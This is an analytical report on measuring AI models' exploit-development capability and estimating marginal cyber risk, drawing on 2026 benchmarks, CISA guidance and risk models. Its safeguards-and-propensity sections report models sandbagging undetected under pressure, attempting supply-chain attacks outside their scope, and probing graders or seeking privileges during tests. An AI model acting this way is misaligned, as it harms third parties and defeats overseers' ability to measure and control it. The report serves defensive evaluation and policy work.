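Operational exploitation potential is the degree to which a capability would produce exploits that work in real attacks. It depends on how well protected the systems are on which the exploits work, how reliably they work across the versions and settings that targets run, and how well they avoid notice for as long as the attacker needs. It also depends on how much computing and human time the exploits take to produce, including failed attempts, how quickly they can be produced compared with how quickly targets patch, and how much the user still has to correct or finish. Lastly, it depends on whether the attacker can get the model in a form that will do the work.

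Nobody has measured most of these conditions for each kind of actor, so the entries below are judgements about a typical novice, criminal group and state service.

| Criterion | Novice | Criminal group | State service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target hardening | Looks for old, neglected systems | Looks for ordinary organisations that patch late | Often has one chosen target, which may be well hardened |
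| Reliability | Cannot repair an exploit that fails | Can accept failures if there are many targets | Needs success at the first attempt, since a failure may expose a zero-day |
| Cost | Has little money | Weighs it against the likely ransom | Seldom gives up because of it |
| Speed against patching | Matters little while old flaws still work | Often decisive for n-days | Matters less for zero-days, which have no patch |
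| Human skill still needed | Almost none, or the attack fails | Some, from an ordinary programmer | Has experts and wants to save their time |
| Stealth | Seldom plans for it | Needs it until the theft or encryption is complete | May need it for months or years |
| Availability | Public services and downloadable models | The same, plus stolen accounts | The same, plus its own models and perhaps stolen ones |

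Suppose one model writes exploits for a hardened browser, but only one in ten works and a specialist needs a day to tell which. A state service could use this model because it has the specialist and can discard the failures in private, but a novice would gain nothing from it. Suppose a second model turns newly announced flaws in remote-access devices into reliable exploits within an hour, for a few dollars and without help, but its exploits fail against every current mitigation. This model would add little for the state service, but it is more dangerous than the first to hospitals with unprotected devices. A developer that tested only for success on hardened targets would wrongly judge the second model safe.

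An exploit has to meet each criterion, and how strict each one is depends on the actor's goal. Adding up points across the criteria would hide a failure on any one of them. For example, an exploit that cannot get past the target's mitigations is worthless, however little it costs. Of the criteria, a developer controls availability most directly.

### Which vulnerabilities attackers use

Analysts can check the table against records of real exploitation. Attackers rely heavily on old, neglected systems. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, a study of 237,687 published vulnerabilities, found that 38% of exploitation attempts targeted flaws published more than ten years earlier. Most exploits also have a narrow reach. Half of the exploited vulnerabilities never turned up in more than 0.02% of organisations, and fewer than 5% reached more than one in ten.

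Severity scores are a poor guide to which flaws attackers will choose. The usual one, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates a flaw from 0 to 10 by its own properties, such as whether an attacker needs an account to use it. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. Its inputs include the flaw's age, the vendor, mentions online and whether exploit code is public. FIRST, an association of security response teams, publishes both. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) notes that EPSS doesn't account for an organisation's defences or the damage an attack would do.

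*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) compared CVSS and EPSS on attacks from December 2022. A defender who fixed every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have covered 82.1% of the flaws that attackers tried to exploit, but would have had to fix 58.1% of all published flaws, about 110,000. With the third version of EPSS, the defender could have reached the same coverage by fixing 7.3%, or just under 14,000. Few organisations could have followed the CVSS rule, since the average company fixed only about 15.5% of its open flaws in a month.

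Jacobs and colleagues help to build EPSS, and it did less well in an outside test. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, took 38,368 vulnerabilities published between March and December 2025 and reconstructed their EPSS and CVSS scores as they stood 30 days after publication. In the following 180 days, CISA added 40 of the 38,368 to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. The top 5% by EPSS score included 16 of those 40 and the top 5% by CVSS score included 5, while a random 5% would have included about 2.

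For the first quarter of 2026 the order was reversed, with CVSS finding 4 of 11 and EPSS finding 3. Eleven cases are too few to support a conclusion, especially since the CVSS result depended on how Martinuz and Ceravolo broke ties. So many flaws scored exactly 9.8 that a different choice among them could have given CVSS anything from 1 to 5. For the 2025 group, no choice among the tied flaws would have raised CVSS above 9. In both periods, more than half of the flaws that CISA later listed were in neither selection.

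The two studies' results differ partly because their tasks differed. Jacobs and colleagues counted any recorded attempt against any published flaw, including old ones. Martinuz and Ceravolo considered only recent flaws that were not yet in the catalogue, which are harder to predict. The catalogue is also short, and in December 2022 it contained only 5.9% of the nearly 8,000 vulnerabilities that attackers were trying to exploit. A flaw's absence from the catalogue is therefore weak evidence that the flaw is safe.

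The number of "critical" vulnerabilities a model can exploit is only loosely related to what attackers do. A developer would learn more by separating the results for flaws on exposed systems, and for flaws that attackers already use, from the rest. Even good exploitation data is incomplete, however. The sensors behind EPSS detect only attacks that someone has configured them to recognise, so the data describes mass exploitation by novices and criminals far better than a state service's use of secret zero-days.

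AI could also change the attack patterns that EPSS learns from. Attackers have ignored most flaws while working exploits were scarce and expensive. If a model makes exploits cheap, some of those flaws may become worth using, and EPSS would be slow to reflect the change because it bases its forecasts on past attacks. The fifth version of EPSS came out on 15 June 2026, after the period that Martinuz and Ceravolo tested. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, from Empirical Security, the company that builds the model, reports that the score for ranking current attacks rose from 0.514 to 0.633 on data from May, where 1 is perfect. That score does not measure how well the ranking will hold up if attackers' costs fall.

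### Directive 26-04

CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-04, of June 2026, uses the evidence on exploitation to set patching deadlines. It revoked an older directive, so federal agencies no longer have to prioritize flaws by CVSS, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. Agencies now use a decision tree based on the four factors: public exposure, known exploitation, full automation and the degree of control an attacker would gain. The result determines whether they must fix a flaw within 3, 14 or 60 calendar days or can leave it until the next system upgrade, according to Carpenter (2026), in *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04*. For the most dangerous combinations, they must also check for an existing intruder, since a patch does not remove one. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to meet the new timelines.

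The four factors overlap with the criteria for operational use. Exposure concerns whether an attacker can reach the target. Full automation means exploitation no longer needs human skill and can spread across many systems with little effort. The directive has no factor for stealth or for who the attacker is, which suits its purpose, because an agency has to patch against every attacker. An AI developer choosing who may use a model, however, needs to distinguish between actors.

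A capable model could change where a flaw falls in the tree. If one step of exploitation used to need a specialist's judgement and a model can now supply it, an attacker can automate the whole process even though the flaw has not changed. Agencies would need up-to-date information to notice this. Carpenter points out that the data on automation and control has not traditionally covered every vulnerability, and that few commercial scanners can use it.

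The directive is also weakest against the most capable exploit developers. A client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), notes that the guidance does not address flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them, or flaws with no patch. Zero-days usually fall into both groups. Against an actor who can produce them, an agency has to rely on mitigations, limiting what an intruder can reach, and detecting the intrusion.

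### Environment, threat source and capability

Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, use a more general method for connecting a capability with an attack. Their E-T-C analysis combines the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies it to several kinds of AI risk and uses the results to define red lines, which are outcomes that nobody should accept, and yellow lines, which are concrete threat scenarios that could lead to those outcomes.

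In the hospital example, the red line might be the simultaneous shutdown of many hospitals. A yellow line would be a ransomware gang (the threat source) running a model on its own computers (the environment) to turn new vulnerabilities into working exploits before hospitals can patch (the capability). If the developer keeps the model on a monitored service for vetted defenders, the capability is the same, but that scenario no longer holds unless the gang steals the model or takes over a defender's account.

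Many AI companies give the third element the most weight. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that their safety frameworks focus mainly on what models can do and on tendencies such as deliberately underperforming in tests. A capability threshold is easier to write and test than a scenario, but it applies equally to a model that only vetted defenders can use and one that anyone can download.

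E-T-C analysis avoids that problem, but its three headings are broad. None is a baseline, so an analyst could describe a convincing scenario in which the gang would have succeeded just as quickly without the model. The headings also don't show which step of the attack is the bottleneck. According to the Shanghai report itself, further claims would need detailed threat modelling. The survey by Rodriguez and colleagues provides some of that detail for the phases of an attack, but only for one kind of expert.

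The environment makes the most difference for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once such a model is public, its developer cannot watch how people use it or withdraw it from those who already have a copy. Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI have since written a separate framework for these models, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026).

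## How exploit-development capability is tested

Testers measure exploit-development capability by giving an AI model flawed software and checking what the model can make it do. The meaning of the score depends on how much help the model gets at the start, what effect counts as success, and which mitigations are on. The main tests of 2026 differ on all of these, so the same model can seem weak on one test and alarmingly capable on another.

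Most tests of exploit development start from a known vulnerability, so that luck in finding a flaw does not affect the result. Many attacks also start this way. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) attributes a large share of real-world harm to n-days, which are vulnerabilities that have already been publicly disclosed.

### Complete exploits

Wang and colleagues assembled ExploitGym from 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the engine that runs web page code in Chrome and Edge) and 193 in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). The model receives the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch.

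To succeed, the model has to retrieve a secret that it can reach only by running code with privileges it should not have. A second AI model then reads the record of the attempt and decides whether the exploit used the flaw named in the task. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret 226 times but got credit for only 157, because it had used some other flaw in the remaining 69 cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 retrieved it 210 times and got credit for 120.

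The stricter count is useful to a defender who wants to know whether a particular flaw is dangerous, but the 226 is more informative about the threat because an attacker can use any flaw that works. When the agent used a different flaw from the one in the task, it had usually come across a more useful one nearby. In rarer cases, it decided that the assigned flaw was hopeless and searched the program for others. ExploitGym therefore also measures some skill at finding flaws, though a model may remember published flaws in old versions of the software.

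Wang and colleagues ran every task with mitigations off, then turned mitigations on and repeated only the tasks that each model had solved.

| Target | Flaws | Mythos Preview, mitigations off | Mythos Preview, on | GPT-5.5, off | GPT-5.5, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8 | 185 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| Total | 898 | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

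The mitigations stopped about 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and more than 80% of GPT-5.5's. Of the five other models, only GPT-5.4 had any exploits left, 3 out of 54. The totals don't show that GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on the kernel in both conditions. Wang and colleagues regard success there as an especially strong sign of advanced ability, because other programs keep disturbing the kernel's memory and a crash gives the attacker very little information.

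GPT-5.5 attempts cost $34.55 on average. Including failed attempts, the cost was about $260 for each of its 120 exploits. An ordinary criminal could afford that, but most of those exploits fail once the mitigations are on.

Nobody knows how many of the 898 flaws can be exploited, so the 157 successes should not be read as a score of 17% out of 100%. The set also leaves out Windows and phones. Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the paper's authors, although the academic authors designed the test. Two AI judges checked most models' successes. Wang and colleagues had compared both judges with human reviewers on 58 attempts. One agreed with the humans every time. The other, a Claude model, was wrong twice, both times crediting an exploit that used an unrelated flaw. Only the Claude judge graded the Mythos Preview runs, so 157 may be slightly too high.

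### Partial progress

A pass-or-fail test gives the same zero to a model that never triggers the flaw and one that fails at the last step. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) instead splits exploit development into 16 capabilities, grouped into five stages. It uses 41 vulnerabilities in the JavaScript engine V8 with its normal mitigations on, including the sandbox that confines damage to the engine's own memory. The model gets the patch and a description, and has 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one tool call. It makes three attempts at each flaw, and a capability counts if the model shows it in any attempt. Ordinary software grades the attempts using secret values that change on every run, so a model cannot earn credit by claiming a success or copying an old answer.

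Lee and Brumley tested eight public models and Mythos Preview. For four of these nine models, the table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which the model showed at least one capability from a given stage. For the last stage it counts only cases in which the model ran code of its own choosing.

| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
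| Triggers the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| Gains some control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| Gets past the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sandbox stopped nearly every public model that got that far. GPT-5.5 ran its own code on one flaw, but only in a separate trial that used OpenAI's coding tool. More turns would probably not have helped the public models much, because their failed attempts did not cluster at the 300-turn limit. Mythos Preview usually completed the exploit once it was past the sandbox. In one case it carried out an approach that Lee and an earlier exploit's author had discussed and rejected as too complex to work reliably.

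Each attempt by Mythos Preview cost $204 on average. With three attempts per flaw, the total came to about $1,400 for each flaw it exploited, including the attempts on flaws it failed to exploit. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws against the deployed version of V8.

With mitigations on, Mythos Preview exploited 18 of 41 V8 flaws in ExploitBench but only 17 of 185 in ExploitGym. The rate was lower in ExploitGym partly because it withholds the patch and allows a single attempt. ExploitGym also includes many flaws found by automated fuzzing, and models exploited these less often than flaws reported by people. A percentage from either test is hard to interpret without a description of the flaws tested and the rules.

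*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) applied staged testing to operating-system kernels, with 25 tasks on Linux and 20 on Windows. Each task requires one building block of an exploit, such as overwriting a chosen piece of kernel memory, rather than full control of the machine. A verifier that the model cannot access checks the effect, and a crash does not count as success.

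The best performer, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 14 of the Linux tasks and 1 of the Windows tasks when it had only a description and the patch. With a proof of concept, it solved 23 Linux tasks and 8 Windows tasks. Across all the models and tools in the study, a proof of concept tripled the success rate, from 7.5% to 22.8%. This supports the practice of leaving proofs of concept out of security announcements, at least against attackers who use models of this strength.

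The study also shows that crashes are a misleading measure of exploit-development capability. Without a proof of concept, Opus 4.6 triggered a kernel fault on 21 of the 25 Linux tasks but solved 14, while GPT-5.4 triggered one on 17 and solved 5. The low Windows scores do not prove that Windows is harder to attack, because Jang and colleagues set different goals on the two systems and gave the models source code only for Linux. They also did not test Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, so their best scores did not reflect the strongest models at the time the study came out.

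### Mythos Preview and its predecessor

The most quoted comparison comes from Anthropic's own testing, which Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* on the day the company announced the model. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 on the same flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained partial control in another 29 runs.

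The 181 are successful attempts, not separate vulnerabilities. Jang and colleagues add that the test environment had no mitigations, so these exploits might not have worked against a Firefox user.

The ratio of about 90 to 1 is also fragile, since one more success for Opus 4.6 would have cut it to 60 to 1. On ExploitGym, the same two models scored 157 and 15, a ratio of about 10 to 1. In both tests, though, the older model rarely finished an exploit and the newer one often did. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the most worrying result of Anthropic's internal testing was Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into building blocks and combine those into complete attacks.

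### Whole intrusions

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, tests advanced models in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must plan and carry out an intrusion over many steps. The ranges test many skills besides exploit development, but not the initial break-in, because the model starts with access to the network.

AISI tested Mythos Preview on two ranges. The attack takes 32 steps in "The Last Ones", a corporate network, and 7 in "Cooling Tower", an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before, including an earlier version of Mythos Preview, so a model's abilities can change noticeably without a new name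 or a public release.

AISI also has a larger set of shorter tasks, in which models find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. It uses these to estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. A task's length is the time an expert takes to complete it, which was measured for just over a third of the tasks and estimated for the rest. AISI estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at 16 minutes.

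In February 2026 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November 2025 estimate of 8 months. The shorter doubling time implies almost a sixfold increase in a year, rather than a little less than threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether the two models mark a new, faster trend or a single jump.

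Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested models with the help of ten security professionals and found that the models' time horizons have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus measured horizons at a 50% success rate and AISI at 80%, so their figures are not directly comparable, but the pace of growth is similar.

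These trends rest on little evidence for the longest tasks. AISI has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and few human timings for them. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even under a deliberately tight limit of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). AISI says that without this limit, models succeed so often that it can't calculate a time horizon.

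### Saturation and contamination

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. ExploitBench became saturated in less than four months. Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench paper is dated 15 May 2026, and on 3 September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a score of 100% for Astra, the company's first model at its Critical level of cyber capability.

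OpenAI scores each flaw as a percentage, based on the capabilities that the model showed in five attempts, and then averages the scores over the 41 flaws. A flaw earns full credit if the model ran its own code in any attempt. A perfect average means that Astra ran its own code at least once on every flaw. Mythos Preview had done so on 18 flaws, with three attempts at each.

OpenAI warns that contamination, the presence of the test's answers or similar material in the training data, may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published vulnerability and used it to run its code. ExploitGym's judge would have rejected this, but ExploitBench's grader checks what the exploit achieved, and its check for running code doesn't verify which flaw was used.

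To reduce contamination, OpenAI built a version of ExploitBench from vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The drop from 100% does not measure contamination alone, because the new flaws may be harder to exploit and OpenAI describes the new results as rates of code execution rather than averages of partial credit. Astra did far better on the new flaws than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported vulnerabilities. Astra cannot have memorized these two from published accounts, so they are better evidence of skill than the perfect score.

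Other researchers have tried to limit contamination without relying on new vulnerabilities. Lee and Brumley used changing secret values, which defeated 429 submissions in which a model had hard-coded a leaked or guessed memory address in its exploit. Such checks can't detect a model that remembers the general approach from a published article. Jang and colleagues could find only three vulnerabilities newer than the models' training data, too few for a useful comparison.

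How much contamination matters depends on the threat model. A model that has memorized published exploits is useful to a ransomware gang that wants to use n-days, so a score that includes memorized exploits is realistic for that threat. The same score would overstate how much the model could help a state service that wants new zero-days.

OpenAI has stopped using two older sets of cyber tests because they were saturated too. Harder tests still show differences between models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports an average success rate on long attack scenarios of 59% for Astra and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models were already strong on Irregular's short challenges. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to noze. If OpenAI ran the full set, Astra solved about 380 flaws, compared with 239 for all the models in Wang and colleagues'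 study combined, including in longer runs.

A faulty grader can limit scores and make a model seem to have stopped improving. SEC-bench Pro tests whether models can find flaws in browser engines, but OpenAI found that the benchmark's public grader could not reliably trace a demonstration back to the right flaw. OpenAI added an AI agent to check which flaw caused each demonstration to work and reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainer.

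### Elicitation and budget

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, using tools, prompts, training and computing budget. An attacker can pick the tools and prompts that work best and keep trying, so a test with only modest elicitation will underestimate what the attacker could get from the model.

The choice of coding tool alone can almost double a model's score. Jang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two tools with the same prompt, tasks and limit on actions. On the Linux tasks with a proof of concept, the model solved 19 of 25 in one tool and 10 of 25 in the other. On Windows, it did better in the second tool, but only by one task.

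Encouragement can help one model and hurt another. In a separate trial, Lee and Brumley's software sent reminders when a model seemed stuck or about to give up. With the reminders, the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox rose from 13 to 22, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical errors. A developer that wants to know a model's upper limit has to try several set-ups and report the best result.

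Training can also raise scores. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that further training a small open-weight model on published exploits improved the quality of its exploits by more than 42.5%. But an AI judge rated that quality against a written list of criteria, and a convincing exploit may still fail when someone runs it. The result suggests that people can make an open-weight model better at writing exploits after its release, but it doesn't measure how many more working attacks they would gain.

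The effect of a larger budget depends on the model. Wang and colleagues extended the time limit from two hours to six for two models. Opus 4.6 achieved nearly all its successes in the first 30 minutes. Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours, so its official score of 157 underestimates what a patient attacker could achieve. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens in its simulated networks, 40 times the limit for its shorter tasks, and found that a higher limit would probably improve the results further.

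Repeated attempts help only with some tasks. Jang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 five times on the tasks with a proof of concept. It solved between 8 and 13 of the 25 Linux tasks in each run but 21 of them at least once, so a single run may badly understate what a persistent attacker could do on tasks like these. On Windows, it averaged 4.8 of 20 tasks per run but solved only 7 at least once. If it had been equally likely to solve each Windows task, it should have solved about 15 across the five runs. It evidently kept solving the same few tasks, and the others were probably beyond it, at least with that budget.

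### Safeguards and deliberate failure

Testers turn off the developer's safeguards to find the limits of a model's ability. Wang and colleagues did this through the access programmes that Anthropic and OpenAI run for approved security researchers. These programmes remove the filters around a model but not its trained tendency to refuse. GPT-5.4 still refused 36 tasks and the Chinese model GLM-5.1 refused 23, and each refusal counted as a failure.

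With OpenAI's normal filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task. The filters blocked it before its first action in 88.2% of cases, and in the rest it never got beyond preliminary study of the target. This result shows what an ordinary customer would get by asking directly, since Wang and colleagues used their standard prompt. It does not show how the filters would hold up against an attacker who spent weeks looking for a way round them. The model's 120 successes without filters approximate what someone could do after stealing the model or getting past its filters.

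A model that recognises a test may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this without the company's monitors noticing in experiments that pushed it to evade them. OpenAI has not reported that Astra does so of its own accord. Still, a low score from a model that can hide deliberate failure is weaker evidence of limited capability than the same score from a model that can't.

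Even without deliberate underperformance, a model can score below its ability if it gives up too early. On ExploitGym, Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks, while its predecessor solved 15. According to the records, Opus 4.7 often gave up early after judging a flaw unexploitable. It may have been less able, or just less persistent. A developer could find out which by encouraging it more or giving it a partly finished exploit to continue.

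Most of these problems lower scores, but contamination and lenient graders raise them. A high score on new flaws is therefore strong evidence of capability if the grader confirmed it by running the exploits. A developer that cites a low score to justify releasing a model should have to show how hard it tried to draw out the model's full ability.

### Capability and propensity

Capability is whether a model can produce an exploit when someone asks for one. Propensity is how likely it is to attack something without being asked or to go beyond what its user allowed. For the ransomware gang, capability matters much more, because the gang will ask for exploits. When the model itself is one of the threat actors, as in the Hugging Face break-in, propensity matters just as much as capability.

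Capability tests sometimes incidentally reveal what a model tends to do, as well as what it can do. Lee and Brumley audited 615 of their runs and found 19 cases in which a model had tried to inspect the grading system or gain extra privileges on the test machine. Their restrictions blocked every attempt. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article for the security company Socket, Gooding reports that Astra went outside its permitted scope in independent tests. Among other things, it attempted attacks on the supply chain, the shared software that other programs depend on.

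OpenAI got a more encouraging result when it simulated more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks. Its monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two findings are compatible because a hacking test gives a model a reason to attack something and ordinary coding seldom does. Neither finding gives a rate for all uses. In a correction to the system card, OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

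Propensity also takes far more runs to measure than capability. A single working exploit proves that a model can write one. But if 54,000 tasks produced no serious violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 18,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a developer whose agents carried out a million tasks a day could expect about 55 violations daily.

### Active defenders

Some tests now use well-protected targets. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack hardened browsers and operating systems, and in Irregular's tests Astra found a flaw in an up-to-date phone that let an app alter text messages it had permission only to read. But a hardened target differs from a network whose owner is watching. In ExploitGym the model can get a fresh copy of the target at any time, and the machines in the kernel study are also reset, so crashes do little to hinder the model.

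Lee and Brumley leave out whether an exploit would work on a slightly different version of the software and whether it would get past security monitoring. AISI's networks were small and had no defenders, and AISI says its results do not show how well models would do against defended systems in the real world.

Accounting for detection could change the results a great deal. If each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones had a 1% chance of alerting a defender who then ended the attack, Mythos Preview's success rate would fall from 60% to about 43%. At 5% per step, it would fall to about 12%. Trying many noisy approaches at each step would raise the chance of detection, while moving quietly might keep it low. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges, which would let it measure how often models set off alarms and what happens when they do.

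## Estimating how much harm a capability adds

Tests can show that a model writes working exploits, but not how many more hospitals would lose patient records as a result. A developer deciding whether to release the model needs to estimate that extra harm. Analysts call it marginal risk, and define it as the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm at the baseline. Researchers have begun to publish such estimates for cyber attacks. The estimates rely mostly on expert judgement, because few experiments have compared people working with and without a model, and companies see only part of the misuse.

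### The arithmetic of marginal risk

Analysts usually split the expected harm from one type of attack into four factors:

Expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor × success rate × loss per success

Suppose 100 gangs each attempt 20 intrusions a year, 10% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected harm is $100 million a year. A new model then attracts 10% more gangs, lets each gang make 20% more attempts, and raises the success rate from 10% to 12%. The expected harm rises to about $158 million, so the marginal risk is $58 million a year. No factor rises by more than 20%, but harm rises by 58% because the factors multiply.

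Multiplying can also exaggerate a model's effect if the attacker runs short of another resource, such as staff. A hypothetical group has 20 usable exploits a year and enough staff for 30 intrusions. Each intrusion uses up one exploit, so the group carries out 20. If a model increases its exploit output tenfold, to 200, the group can still staff only 30 intrusions. If half of all intrusions succeed and each success causes $400,000 in damage, the expected harm rises from $4 million to $6 million. Multiplying the original harm by ten would have given $40 million.

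The result changes if the model also does some of the work after the break-in. If it halved the staff time per intrusion, the group could carry out 60 a year, and the expected harm would be $12 million. Real exploits can also be reused, and one that works on a common remote-access device may open hundreds of networks before their owners patch it. A group with such an exploit was probably already limited by staff time, so more exploits would help it only if they gave it access to better targets.

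The estimate also depends on the baseline. If the group could already get 200 exploits from a rival's model, the new model adds nothing, although AI as a whole has added ten intrusions a year. A developer can therefore truthfully report a small marginal risk while the total risk keeps growing. If ten successive models each raise harm by 10% over the previous level, harm ends up at about 2.6 times its starting level.

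### Nine attack scenarios

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the four factors for nine scenarios, each with a particular attacker, target and method. The last column shows how the AI of late 2025 changed the estimated yearly loss, compared with attackers getting no useful help from AI.

| Attacker | Attack | Estimated risk with AI |
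|---|---|---|
| Amateur criminal | Phishing and invoice fraud | Higher |
| One to three criminals | Data theft with bought passwords | Higher |
| One to three criminals | Phishing to steal passwords for sale | Higher |
| Criminal group of about ten | Knocking a company's services offline | Higher |
| Criminal group of about ten | Ransomware against a small company | Higher |
| Criminal group of about ten | Ransomware against a large company | Lower |
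| Leading state-level group | Sabotage of a regional electricity company | Higher |
| Leading state-level group | Sabotage of a major electricity company | Higher |
| Top unit of a leading state | Theft of weapons designs | Lower |

Murray and colleagues kept only realistic scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. Because these nine scenarios are not a representative sample of all cyber attacks, finding an increase in seven of them does not mean that AI helps with seven in nine attacks.

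For each scenario, they began with the baseline. They broke the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics, such as getting in or moving between machines. The attacker has to succeed at every tactic in the scenario, so the probability that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities for each step, each one assuming success at the step before.

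In the scenario of ransomware against a small company, the gang has a 60% baseline chance of getting in through a flaw in an internet-facing application. It then has a 50% chance of running its code, 70% of gaining higher privileges, 65% of reaching other machines, 80% of deploying the ransomware and about 30% of being paid. Multiplied together, these give a 3.3% chance that an attempt ends in payment, or slightly less with the near-certain steps that the experts did not have to estimate. A better exploit mainly helps the gang get in, and even one that never failed would raise the overall chance only to 5.5%. A larger effect would have to come from help with later steps or from more attacks.

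Staffing limits the number of attacks here, as in the example of the 30 intrusions. Murray and colleagues assume that six of the gang's ten members work on attacks and that an average attempt takes about five working days, since many fail early. That would allow six attempts a week, but they halve the figure to about 150 a year because a small group could hardly manage so many at once. Evidence from past attacks suggested 350, and they settled on 200 as the most likely value. A better exploit would not speed up choosing victims, moving through their networks by hand or negotiating, which make up much of the work.

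### From benchmark scores to probabilities

To estimate what AI changes, Murray and colleagues linked each factor to one of two benchmarks. Cybench consists of short hacking puzzles, ordered by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench uses real vulnerabilities from bug-bounty programmes, which an AI model ranked by difficulty. An expert looks at one task, assumes attackers have an AI system that can solve it and everything easier, and estimates the factor's value under that assumption. The expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range.

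For ransomware against a small company, each expert had to make 50 estimates, one for each of five tasks under each of ten factors. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They gave their estimates, discussed them in an online workshop and then revised them. For the other eight scenarios, the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five invented experts, including a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert checked its estimates for implausible values.

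A computer then drew a value for every factor from one expert's ranges, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times with different experts' ranges to produce a spread of possible yearly losses. Murray and colleagues represent each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which probabilities depend on which others. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also uses Bayesian networks, to help decision-makers set thresholds.

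The method also has to turn a real model's score into a single point on the difficulty scale, which it does crudely. On BountyBench, OpenAI's o3 had found 5 of 47 vulnerabilities, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so Murray and colleagues treated the model as able to find the 14 easiest vulnerabilities and no others. The model had actually missed 12 of those 14 and found three much harder ones.

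### Why two of the estimates fell

The largest increase was for amateur phishing. The simulated experts thought that AI could already write personalised emails and collect information about victims. Apart from this case, Murray and colleagues found no clear link between the attacker's skill and how much AI helped. For the scenario in which attackers sabotage a major electricity company, the simulated experts said that current AI could not meaningfully help with sophisticated exploits. They expected this to change once a model could solve nearly everything in the benchmarks, and at that level the total risk estimates rose significantly again.

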